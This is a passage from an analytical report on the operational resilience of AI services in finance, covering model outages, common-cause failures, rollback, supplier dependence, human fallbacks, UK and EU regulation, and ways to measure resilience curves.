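We can learn little about wrong answers from these results, because about three quarters of the incidents produced the general code for a server error and only about five involved invalid output. Records of high-severity incidents are a good source on outages, but they would contain few failures like the nine days of irrelevant documents after the re-indexing job.

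### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. It works only if the remaining components can carry the full load when one fails. If *n* servers share the work equally and each is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, losing one raises the load on each of the others to *un*/(*n* − 1). For example, if three servers are each 70% busy and one fails, the other two would need to be 105% busy.

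On 19 July 2026, OpenAI lost one copy of a regional database during cloud maintenance, and the remaining capacity could not handle the full workload (OpenAI, 2026). Slow and failed database requests made the caches less effective, which put more load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic out of the region. Engineers began moving traffic by hand 38 minutes after the trouble started, and service was back to normal 19 minutes later.

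Even with enough spare capacity, two components can fail together. Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. Let each component be down with probability *p*, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause it shares with the other. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if the components were independent. A bank that assumed independence would expect both components to be down for about 53 minutes a year, whereas the model predicts about nine and a half hours.

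A third copy with the same shared cause would reduce this only to about 8.8 hours, because it removes only the outages caused by coincidental failures. Halving β would reduce it to about 5.2 hours. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes a shared cause in another outage from before 2025. Maintenance on one database made both of its read-only copies fail at once, and up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed.

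Suppose the bank buys chatbots from two vendors that use the same base model, and each chatbot is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the base model's outages cause half of each chatbot's downtime, β is 0.5 and both chatbots are down at once for about 44 hours a year. Buying the second chatbot therefore only halves the time the bank has no working chatbot. The same calculation applies if the vendors use different models in one cloud region, with β as the share of downtime that the region causes.

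The value of β also depends on the kind of failure. Two copies of one model in different regions seldom lose power together, but they will probably make the same mistakes. Two different models may make different mistakes, but one power failure can stop both if they run in the same region. Someone choosing a backup has to decide whether it is meant to protect against outages or model mistakes.

Estimating β is difficult because a service has few outages to learn from. In the Microsoft engineers' sample, only 4% of incidents affected more than one endpoint, but this figure may overstate how well endpoints are isolated. The sample omits the severity levels where one would expect the widest outages, and counting incidents ignores how long each one lasted. A list of what two services share may be more useful than an estimate of β.

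Such a list should cover more than the model and the region. On 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. After connections began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks started dropping traffic in other regions too. Two regions from the same provider were therefore less independent than they looked. Login systems are also shared. Two days earlier, a database fault at OpenAI stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT, Codex (its programming assistant) and its API platform, although the models kept responding.

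Sometimes one route to a supplier keeps working when another fails. During the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported errors on its websites while its API and mobile apps kept working.

Diversity, meaning the use of components that differ in design, lowers β. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and also offers them through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The 2025 routing bug, which misdirected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect these outside platforms. A bank with access through two platforms could have avoided most of the trouble without changing models. However, each kind of chip needs its own optimisations and tests.

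### A routine update at OpenAI, June 2025

An outage at OpenAI shows how one shared cause can disable many machines at once, including spares. Late on 9 June 2025, Pacific time, a scheduled daily update to the operating system restarted the network management service on many GPU servers. The restart conflicted with another networking program on them, and the servers lost all their network routes. Their accelerators still worked, but requests could no longer reach them.

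Alerts went off immediately. At 1:45 a.m. the error rate was still about 5%, while engineers redistributed the remaining capacity. At 2:00 they started re-imaging the affected machines (reinstalling each one from a clean copy). Errors were worst from then until 8:00, peaking at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. OpenAI does not explain why errors rose so long after the update. One possible reason is that demand grew as the working day began in Europe, while capacity was still low.

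Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the servers' network connections quickly, and OpenAI says this lengthened the recovery. An automated restart of the remaining machines began only at 6:49 a.m. The main API models were all working by 9:40 a.m., and everything was back by 3:00 p.m., more than 15 hours after the update.

OpenAI needed either a faster repair or a way to stop one update from reaching so many servers. Better detection would hardly have helped. Afterwards, OpenAI replaced automatic daily updates on these machines with controlled ones and changed the settings so that the two networking programs no longer conflicted. It also began checking other machines for similar risks and planning regular recovery drills.

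### Pinning, staged release and rollback

Turning off automatic updates lets a system's owner decide when it changes. Version pinning does the same for a rented model. A supplier may offer a model under a general name that always leads to the newest version, and also under an exact name for each version. If the bank requests an exact version, it can test the next one before switching. It will eventually have to switch, because suppliers withdraw old versions.

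Pinning a model's version also doesn't guarantee that the software running it stays the same. In late August 2025 Anthropic changed the code that selects each token and removed a workaround added the previous December. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. After the change, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model's weights had not changed, so a customer who had pinned the version could still have received faulty answers. Regular tests with a fixed set of questions are therefore a useful complement to pinning.

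In a staged release, engineers give a new version to a small group of users, often called a canary group, and then to more users if nothing goes wrong. This catches large failures quickly but can take weeks to catch small ones. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, and 1% of them, or 100 a day, go to the new version. If the new version raises the rate of wrong answers from 5% to 50%, the problem will be obvious within a day. If it raises the rate from 5% to 6%, the bank needs about 4,000 marked answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, and collecting them would take nearly six weeks. Anthropic used canary groups, but it relied on evaluations too noisy to distinguish a small fault from normal variation.

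The size of each deployment stage also matters. On 12 February 2026, the start of a routine deployment at OpenAI removed a setting needed to route requests (OpenAI, 2026). The deployment covered only some clusters of servers, but those clusters carried most of ChatGPT's traffic. Successful requests fell by about 35%, and retries added to the load. Because the new software had the correct setting, engineers fixed the problem by letting it replace the old software on the affected clusters. They paused the rollout before it reached other clusters.

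More often the quickest repair is a rollback to the last version that worked. Engineers can do this before they understand the fault. Anthropic reversed its token-selection change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the problem on that model. OpenAI (2026) ended a 40-minute overload on 14 July 2026 by reversing a change in traffic routing.

A rollback does not always bring immediate recovery. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI (2026) made one internal service repeatedly open connections to a component that several products shared. Engineers disabled the change, but they also had to move traffic elsewhere while systems recovered, and some customers had trouble for over two hours. A rollback can also cause a mismatch if it restores only one of two parts that must be compatible. For example, a bank that restores its old retrieval index must also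 restore the old query encoder.

Configuration needs the same care as software. The outages of 12 February, 2 June, 14 July and 25 July all involved configuration. In the last of these, OpenAI installed an incompatible update that disrupted logins and other functions twice in three hours (OpenAI, 2026). A bank that tests each new model for weeks but lets anyone quickly change a routing rule is still exposed to such outages.

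### Replacing one supplier with another

If the supplier itself is down, the bank may want to send its questions to another supplier. The usual preparation is an adapter, a layer of software that translates the bank's requests into each supplier's format and the replies back into one common format. The chatbot calls the adapter, so it doesn't need to be changed when the bank switches suppliers.

The adapter also has to interpret errors. In the outage of 2 June 2026, Codex rejected requests with the "too many requests" error code because the component that counted requests was unhealthy. An adapter that treated this code as a real rate limit would slow down and wait when it should switch. It could instead keep its own count and treat the code as a fault whenever the bank is well below its limit.

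Translating formats is easier than matching the old model's behavior. A substitute model can run perfectly and still break the service, because the surrounding software was adjusted to the old model's behavior. Engineers often refine a prompt by trial and error until it works with one model, and another model may follow the same prompt too literally or refuse questions that the old one answered. The banking software may require a bare data record, while the substitute puts a polite sentence in front of it. A typed interface would then reject every reply, and customers would face an outage even though both the supplier and the model were working.

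Replacing a model can also cause less visible trouble, because a threshold set for the old model may not suit the new one. Suppose a judge model scores the chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 and the bank blocks any answer below 0.70. If the scores of good answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the bank blocks about 7% of them. A substitute judge might separate good answers from bad ones equally well but score every answer 0.10 lower. The bank would then block 31% of its good answers until somebody lowered the threshold to 0.60. Settings may also need adjusting when the model stays the same. After correcting its token-selection code, Anthropic advised that some customers might, in rare cases, benefit from adjusting top-p, a threshold that controls which tokens the model may choose from.

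It therefore makes sense to prepare a complete set for each supplier, with the exact model version, its own prompt, the expected output format, and thresholds measured on that model. Sending a small share of ordinary questions to the backup would show whether the set still works. This costs money, and the adapter adds a component that can fail for both suppliers at once. The adapter may also tempt the bank to use only the features that all its suppliers offer.

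The other supplier may also be unavailable. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports three different explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. SpaceXAI said the Memphis outage had also affected companies that use its computers, but nobody has confirmed a common cause. The timing is also unclear. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the start of all three at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, but OpenAI dated its routing error to 7:43.

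Switching suppliers can itself be a shared cause of failure. If a large supplier fails and thousands of its customers turn to the same competitor, the competitor may be overloaded. A bank can reduce this risk by reserving capacity in advance or by running a smaller model on its own servers.

The bank also has to decide when to switch suppliers. OpenAI's outage in February 2026 lasted 20 minutes, probably less time than many teams would need to agree to switch by hand. The one in June 2025 lasted more than 15 hours. Engineers seldom know at the start how long an outage will last, so the bank needs to decide beforehand how long to wait and who can order the switch.

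## What must the organisation provide?

The organisation must decide when to leave a failed supplier and which staff will take over the work. A bank can comply with most rules on AI without making these decisions, because those rules mainly concern the quality of the system.

### Two kinds of rules

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Jonathan Shelby, University of Oxford, July 2026) sorts the rules for AI in finance into two groups. One group concerns whether an AI system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair, transparent and accountable. It includes the EU's AI Act, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The other group assumes that systems fail and concerns whether a service survives when one does. It includes the UK's operational resilience rules and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

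| | Trustworthy-AI rules | Operational resilience rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The model or AI system | The important business service |
| Idea of failure | Harm, bias, opacity or prohibited use | Unavailability, intolerable disruption or failure to recover |
| View of suppliers | Sources of documentation and proof of conformity | Dependencies that may be hard to replace and that many firms share |

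Someone applying the first group of rules to the bank's fraud model might check whether it wrongly blocks more payments from some customers than from others, while the second group would lead them to check whether customers could still pay without the model. Passing either check does not mean the model will pass the other.

Shelby goes further and says that a firm can meet every trustworthiness requirement and still be wholly exposed to disruption. This overstates the separation, because NIST's framework, which he puts in the first group, also calls for ways to override a system, respond to incidents and recover (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, 2025).

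Model-risk and data-science teams usually handle trustworthiness, while resilience teams and the chief operating officer handle continuity. This division within firms may matter more than having separate rules for the two. According to Shelby, these teams rarely share a list of systems, so a firm may test a model for fairness without recording which service depends on it. He gives no figures for how common this is.

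### Mapping and ranking dependencies

Shelby proposes a conceptual five-step method, the AI Resilience Framework. He illustrates it with three simplified examples but reports no trial in a working firm, so nobody yet knows whether firms that follow it withstand more disruption.

The first step is to list every AI component that each important service relies on. Components are easy to miss because a supplier may add a model to software the bank already uses, or a project team may connect one to a workflow without telling the people who keep the list.

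The second step is to rate each component's criticality, which is how badly its failure would harm the service, and its substitutability, which is how easily the bank could continue without it. A component is substitutable if the bank could adopt another model or supplier in an acceptable time, degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as rules or manual work, and irreducible if neither is possible. The two ratings place each component in one of four tiers.

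| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Board attention, assurance from the supplier, an exit plan, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | A tolerance for running without it, and regular rehearsal of the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Containment, and a watch for its becoming critical |
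| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby's table does not assign a tier to a component that is degradable and has low criticality, though Tier 4 seems the natural choice. The scales are also coarse, and he suggests that a later version could score the time and effort needed to replace each component.

A component can move to a different tier even if nobody changes the software. Shelby puts a customer-service chatbot in Tier 2 as long as the firm keeps a contact centre that can handle the questions. If managers see how well the chatbot works and cut the contact centre, the chatbot moves toward Tier 1.

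### Retiring the old rules engine

Another of Shelby's examples is transaction monitoring, in which a bank searches payments for signs of crime such as money laundering. Suppose the bank uses a rules engine, which flags payments that match fixed rules, such as several large transfers to a new account within a day. It then installs a machine-learned model that finds more of the suspicious payments. While the rules engine still works, the model is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. Once the bank retires the engine and has no other way to monitor payments, the model becomes irreducible and moves to Tier 1.

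Retiring the engine could easily look like routine cleanup. The engine costs money to run, the model is more accurate, and reviewers checking the model's fairness and documentation would find nothing wrong. Whoever rates the model's substitutability, however, has to notice that the bank has given up its only fallback.

For a bank in this position, Shelby recommends getting assurance about the model and its supplier, monitoring for silent degradation, and planning for the model's loss, perhaps by maintaining a set of rules as a fallback. Storing the old software is not enough, because people have to keep the rules up to date and investigate the payments they flag. If the model produces 200 alerts a day and the cruder rules produce 1,000, the fallback needs five times as many investigators.

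### Tolerances for wrong answers

Shelby's third step concerns the impact tolerance, which is the greatest disruption to a service that an organisation has decided in advance it can accept. Firms usually express it as a length of time, so a bank might accept four hours without card payments. Silent degradation would never breach a time limit, so Shelby wants firms to decide how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed.

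He doesn't give a formula, but a bank could count the extra errors since a fault began. If *n*(*t*) is the number of payments an hour, *e*(*t*) the error rate and *e*<sub>0</sub> the normal error rate, then after *T* hours the extra errors are

$$X=\int_0^T n(t)\,\bigl[e(t)-e_0\bigr]\,dt.$$

This measure puts outages and wrong answers on the same scale. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 payments an hour and normally gets 5% of them wrong. If each failed payment counts as an error, a four-hour outage adds 10,000 × 0.95 × 4 = 38,000 errors. If drift raises the error rate to 9%, the bank makes 400 extra errors an hour and reaches 38,000 after 95 hours, just under four days. A bank that took 4.2 days to notice, the average for silent degradation in Paul and Nandy's incidents, would have exceeded its tolerance.

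The bank also needs to measure the error rate quickly. Customers' fraud reports arrive too late, but if analysts checked 500 randomly chosen payments with customers each day, a rise from 5% to 9% would usually be clear within a day. Shelby accepts that such monitoring is much harder for a rented model, because the bank cannot see inside it and the supplier may change it without notice. A simple count also gives a declined coffee payment the same weight as a stolen house deposit, so the bank would probably want to weight errors by their cost.

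Firms may not need new rules to do this. By Shelby's own account, the UK rules define an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable duration or extent of disruption, and a number of wrong decisions measures extent.

### People as a fallback

The fourth step is to maintain real fallbacks. Other sections of a bank's plan may cover backup models and rules, but many plans end with a person taking over. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only in a document is not a control, and that human oversight is a control only if the bank has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise doing it.

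The number of staff is the easiest part to check. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and a person needs six minutes for each. Replacing the chatbot would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 143 people working seven hours each. If the bank has kept 30 people, they can answer about a fifth of the questions. This could still be a useful fallback if the bank has decided which questions to answer first, such as those about stolen cards, and how long the others can wait.

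People's skill is harder to judge while the AI is working. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. This finding does not show how well the newer agents would do if the assistant failed. They might have learned faster with its help or come to depend on it.

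Liu and colleagues propose giving less experienced staff occasional tasks without AI, and rehearsing for periods when the AI is unavailable or gives poor answers. The paper reports no trial of either. Related evidence suggests that one training course would not be enough. A meta-analysis of 37 studies of general resilience training at work found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations soon after training, but only 0.07 at a later follow-up. Those programmes did not teach people to take over from AI, so they are only loosely comparable.

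### How people perform when the advice is wrong

A person may also have to work with an AI that is still running but has become unreliable. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public experiments in which a total of 1,074 people made decisions with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

In the clearest test, one group of participants chose chess moves in 30 trials, and after the twentieth the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20%. In the ten trials before the change, 69.6% of their final moves were good. This fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. Among the 48 people in this group who had done well enough beforehand to allow a comparison, about 8% got back to 90% of their earlier level. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so they could still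 play as well as before, but the bad advice made their final moves worse.

Three of the other experiments included occasional misleading advice among correct advice, and recorded each person's answer before and after seeing it.

| Task | Participants | Correct before misleading advice | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
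| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The dermatology participants, who averaged 15.5 years of experience, lost less than the art participants, who were not experts. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for art. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for art. The tasks and people differed, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. In the art experiment, the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A bank that taught its analysts only to distrust the fraud model could therefore lose much of the model's benefit.

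In the trip-planning task, participants did much worse on some versions than on others after seeing misleading advice, but most of this difference existed before they saw the advice. An organisation that recorded only final decisions might therefore blame the AI for errors its staff would have made anyway.

Making people aware of their limits may not help much. In the fifth experiment, a tutorial on logical reasoning improved the self-assessments of people who had misjudged their own performance, but it did not noticeably improve their answers when the AI misled them. The estimated change was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to 6.0, so a modest benefit remains possible.

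Changing how people see the advice looks more promising. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, reported by Liu and colleagues, interfaces that made people think harder about a recommendation reduced overreliance on the AI, although participants liked them less. People can also rely too much on human advice. When Gaube and colleagues gave physicians wrong advice about chest X-rays, the physicians' accuracy fell whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human expert.

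These results come from experiments, but Liu examined the data while developing the measures, so the results need confirmation in new experiments. The stress test that Liu recommends for comparing interfaces is still a proposal. The experiments used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about skills that fade over months or about what happens when an AI disappears altogether.

Human review is a common safeguard, but it is not an independent check on the fraud model if the analyst sees the model's score before judging a payment. A bad score can then mislead both the software and the analyst, which is another common-cause failure. The bank can reduce this risk by having the analyst record a judgement before looking at the score. Liu and colleagues suggest training people the same way.

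### Authority to stop the system

Noticing a fault does little good if nobody on duty is allowed to act on it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat detection and the authority to pause a system as equally necessary, and say that staff need a documented way to take over.

The person with this authority will usually have to use it before the facts are clear. Suppose an engineer on night duty thinks there is a 20% chance that the fraud model is broken. A broken model would cost the bank £50,000 an hour, while the fallback rules cost £4,000 an hour in extra fraud and declined payments. Leaving the model running costs £10,000 an hour on average, so the engineer should switch to the rules. Switching is worthwhile under the cost rule for uncertain answers whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 4,000/50,000, or 8%. Waiting three hours for a director's approval would cost £18,000 more on average than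 switching immediately.

In four out of five such cases, the model will turn out to be fine. If managers then criticise the engineer for a needless interruption, the next engineer will probably wait for proof. The bank has to set the threshold in advance and treat a stop that meets it as a correct decision, whatever the investigation finds. Edmondson's study of 51 manufacturing teams, which Liu and colleagues cite, supports this indirectly. Teams whose members felt safe to speak up also showed more learning behaviour. The study found an association rather than a cause, and factory teams may differ from teams that run software.

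The authority to respond to a fault should include rolling back to an earlier version without first explaining what went wrong. People who are not engineers also need a way to report problems to someone who can act, since a fraud analyst, for example, may be the first to see that the scores look strange.

### Responding to incidents and learning from them

Woods lists working at cross-purposes and holding on to an outdated explanation among the ways adaptation can fail. Both are easy to imagine during a software incident. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, for example, engineers at first suspected an attack. A larger team would not necessarily have found the cause sooner. It might have helped to have one person coordinate the work and another look for evidence against the leading explanation, though a single case cannot show how much.

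After a silent failure, the organisation needs a further stage of response, because restoring the service does not correct the answers it has already given. Suppose the bank's chatbot had used a mismatched retrieval index for nine days, as in the case that Paul and Nandy describe. At 10,000 questions a day, it would have given 90,000 answers, and some customers might have missed a payment or paid an unnecessary fee because of them. To find those customers, the bank needs a record of each answer, the documents behind it, and the versions of the model and index in use. It also needs someone with the authority to contact and compensate customers. Without records set up beforehand, the bank may never learn whom it misled, even if engineers can repair the index in an hour.

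Liu and colleagues suggest that, after an incident, the organisation should review where the useful correction came from and how long it took to reach the right person. This can reveal a weakness that a purely technical review would miss. If the same specialist solves every difficult case, the team may look well coordinated while depending on someone who could be on holiday during the next incident or leave the company.

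Incident reviews are better at preventing repeat failures than new kinds of failure. In Wu's agent runtime, new checks could stop most of the early silent incidents from happening again, but the old audit had missed most of them because nobody had thought to check for them. Remedies also take time to carry out, and Cloudflare had a second large outage 17 days after the first.

A bank that adds a rule after every incident may become better prepared for known faults but slower to handle new ones. Woods sees this danger in pressure to follow procedure. The bank still needs procedures, since an engineer woken at 2 a.m. shouldn't have to work out how to roll back a change. But it also needs some staff with spare time, broad knowledge of the system, and permission to depart from the plan.

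### Dependence on a few suppliers

Shelby's last step is to look at suppliers as well as individual components. In his third example, a firm uses one supplier's language model for its chatbot, several internal tools, and a program that reads new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but one outage would stop them all.

Suppose five services each depend on a supplier that is down 1% of the time. With five independent suppliers, at least one service is down about 4.9% of the time, but all five are almost never down together. With one shared supplier, all five are down together 1% of the time. Each service has the same average downtime in both cases, so relying on one supplier does more harm only if simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones. They will be worse if the same 30 people in the contact centre are the fallback for every service, and a bank that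 checks each fallback separately could count those people five times.

UK financial firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers for AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. A bank cannot learn from even an accurate assurance how its own service would behave without the supplier.

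Careful firms can also create a shared weakness without knowing it. Each may choose the same supplier for good reasons, and none can see how many others have done so. Shelby accepts that his framework cannot solve this problem, because only an authority with information from the whole sector can assess it.

### How UK and EU rules apply

The UK deals with shared suppliers through its regime for critical third parties. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes these third parties as providers whose services are important to the country's financial stability and whose failure could affect many firms at once. The Treasury designates the providers, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA then oversee the resilience of the services those providers supply to the financial sector.

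UK financial regulators began overseeing the first four critical third parties on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. These are the UK or European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine firms now designated.

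Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England that an AI supplier could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. The designated cloud companies also host or develop AI models, but designation covers only specific services that matter to the whole system, so regulators do not necessarily oversee those models. Designation also does not relieve a bank of any duty, and the FCA states that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures.

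The UK has no separate resilience rules for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators do not plan AI-specific rules for finance because they think the existing rules on operational resilience and outsourcing already cover AI. The duties to map services, set tolerances and test scenarios therefore extend to models. Breeden calls this approach technology-agnostic and says the PRA has made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026.

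Much of the official guidance from 2026 concerns attacks that use AI. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said that the most advanced models can already do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly. They said the statement introduces no new expectations. An industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs has also published two scenarios for firms to rehearse, but both involve attackers using AI and neither covers a bank's own model slowly getting worse.

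Faster repairs can disrupt a service, as OpenAI's routine update did in June 2025. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, reports that an FCA review told firms to consider whether they can make urgent repairs at an appropriate pace while managing the risks of the changes. The review also suggests considering important business services when choosing which vulnerabilities to fix first. Firms can use the map from Shelby's first step for this.

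The FCA has begun to address dependence on AI more directly. In October it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk of firms relying too heavily on AI providers. In November the FCA added expectations for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

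In the EU, DORA has applied since January 2025. Shelby explains that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA, so the firm's duties on risk management, resilience testing, incident reporting and suppliers extend to it. The EU also oversees critical suppliers under DORA, and in November 2025 it designated 19 technology companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). In January 2026, UK and EU regulators signed a memorandum on cooperating in this oversight.

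The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Shelby describes the postponement as a provisional agreement, but it has since become law. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A bank under DORA must already plan for losing the model that assesses its loan applications, although the AI Act's high-risk duties for that model do not start until December 2027.

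## How can resilience be measured and tested?

DORA and the UK's resilience rules both require a bank to test how its services cope with disruption. To judge the results, the bank must first decide what to measure. A robustness test measures performance at the moment a disturbance arrives, but customers also care how long the disruption lasts.

### The resilience curve

Engineers usually start by plotting a service's performance over time, which gives a resilience curve. Let *Q*(*t*) be the performance at time *t*, where 1 is normal and 0 means that nothing works. For the fraud check, *Q* could be the share of payments it gets right, divided by the usual share. After a sudden fault, the curve typically falls, stays low for a while and climbs back.

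*Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017), a paper on protecting power networks, measures robustness by the depth of the initial fall. For the total loss, it uses the area between the ideal curve and the actual one:

$$L=\int_0^T \bigl[Q_{\text{ideal}}(t)-Q(t)\bigr]\,dt.$$

INCOSE's *on evaluating system resilience by the degree of order disruption* uses a power system to explain the units: megawatts lost over time add up to lost megawatt-hours. Here *Q* is a fraction, so the loss is in performance-days when time is measured in days. One performance-day equals the loss from a complete one-day outage.

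Suppose one bank's fraud check drifts and loses 10% of its performance for ten days before anyone notices. Another bank's fraud check crashes on half its servers and loses 50% for an hour.

| Service | Robustness score at the moment of disturbance | Duration | Loss in performance-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.90 | 10 days | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Crashing | 0.50 | 1 hour | 0.50 × 1/24 ≈ 0.02 |

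The robustness score ranks the drifting service first, although that service loses 48 times as much. Ranking by loss is better for a bank, where ten wrong decisions do roughly the same harm whether they come in a minute or a week. It would work poorly for a car's brakes, because a large drop in performance lasting half a second can kill someone.

A simple model shows where the loss comes from. Suppose performance falls by *D* and stays down for a time *T*<sub>d</sub> until someone notices. Repair then shrinks the remaining loss at a constant rate *k*, so that

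$$L = D\left(T_d+\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

If performance drops by 10%, people notice after 4.2 days (the average for silent degradation in Paul and Nandy's incidents), and the repair has 1/*k* equal to two hours, the loss is about 0.43 performance-days. Repairing twice as fast would save only 0.004 performance-days, while noticing twice as fast would save 0.21.

*Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), a paper on large networks of computer-controlled equipment, also derives the cumulative impact from the size of the peak and the speed of return. The derivation holds only near the system's normal state. Software that restarts all at once does not recover smoothly, so the formula above is a rough guide at best.

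The same paper argues that no single number can capture resilience, as the loss integral shows. A complete outage for one day and a 10% loss for ten days both come to 1.0 performance-days, but only the complete outage would breach a bank's four-hour tolerance for outages. The integral also counts an hour at midnight the same as an hour at midday, unless the bank weights each hour by the number of payments, as in the earlier count of extra errors. It makes sense to report the depth, duration and area of the loss together.

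Many researchers report only part of a system's resilience. Moskalenko and colleagues found papers that measured only robustness, and a comparison of algorithms for concept drift that considered only the speed of recovery.

The choice of *Q* matters even more than the choice of summary. If the bank with the drifting model used uptime as *Q*, the curve would stay at 1 and the measured loss would be zero, even as the model drifted.

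### Finding the stages automatically

To measure how long a failure lasted, an analyst has to decide when it began. In the drifting fraud check, the failure lasted ten days if measured from the first wrong score, but perhaps only a few hours if measured from the first complaint.

In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) trained four kinds of classifier to place these boundaries by labelling every point on a curve as normal operation, absorption or recovery. Software can then compute measures such as the rate of decline, the depth, the time spent in the degraded state and the rate of recovery, without relying on an analyst's judgement.

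The data came from 457 simulated runs of Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks, each 200 seconds long. After 40 seconds, the researchers switched off one, two or three of the four transmitters, then restored them 20 or 40 seconds later. *Q* was the probability that a packet of data arrived. The researchers trained the classifiers on 365 runs and tested them on the other 92. They then tested the same classifiers, without further training, on 270 simulated runs of an airport in bad weather, where *Q* fell as the queues of aircraft grew.

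The best classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 74.3% to 99.4%, depending on the stage and the system. Errors in the overall resilience measures were 0.35–0.82% for the networks and 1.65–9.56% for the airport. The airport result is encouraging because queues of aircraft recover quite differently from radio links.

All the data were simulated, however, and the network runs followed the standard pattern of one fall and one recovery. The Cloudflare network failed, recovered and failed again within minutes, and a drifting model may decline for weeks without a clear starting point. The study does not show how well the classifiers would work on either pattern. Strzoda and colleagues also merged the adaptation stage into normal operation, since performance looked the same in both. This was reasonable for their purpose, but their method cannot distinguish a service that adapted after a failure from one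 that only returned to its old state. The method also needs a performance curve, so a team cannot use it without measuring the quality of its service's answers.

### How much normal performance to give up

Protection usually costs something on ordinary days. A quality gate delays good answers, and a simpler model that copes better with missing data may catch less fraud. Moskalenko and colleagues cite an objective for making this trade-off:

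$$g^*=\arg\max_{g\in G}\ \bigl\{\eta\,J(g)+(1-\eta)\,R(g)\bigr\}.$$

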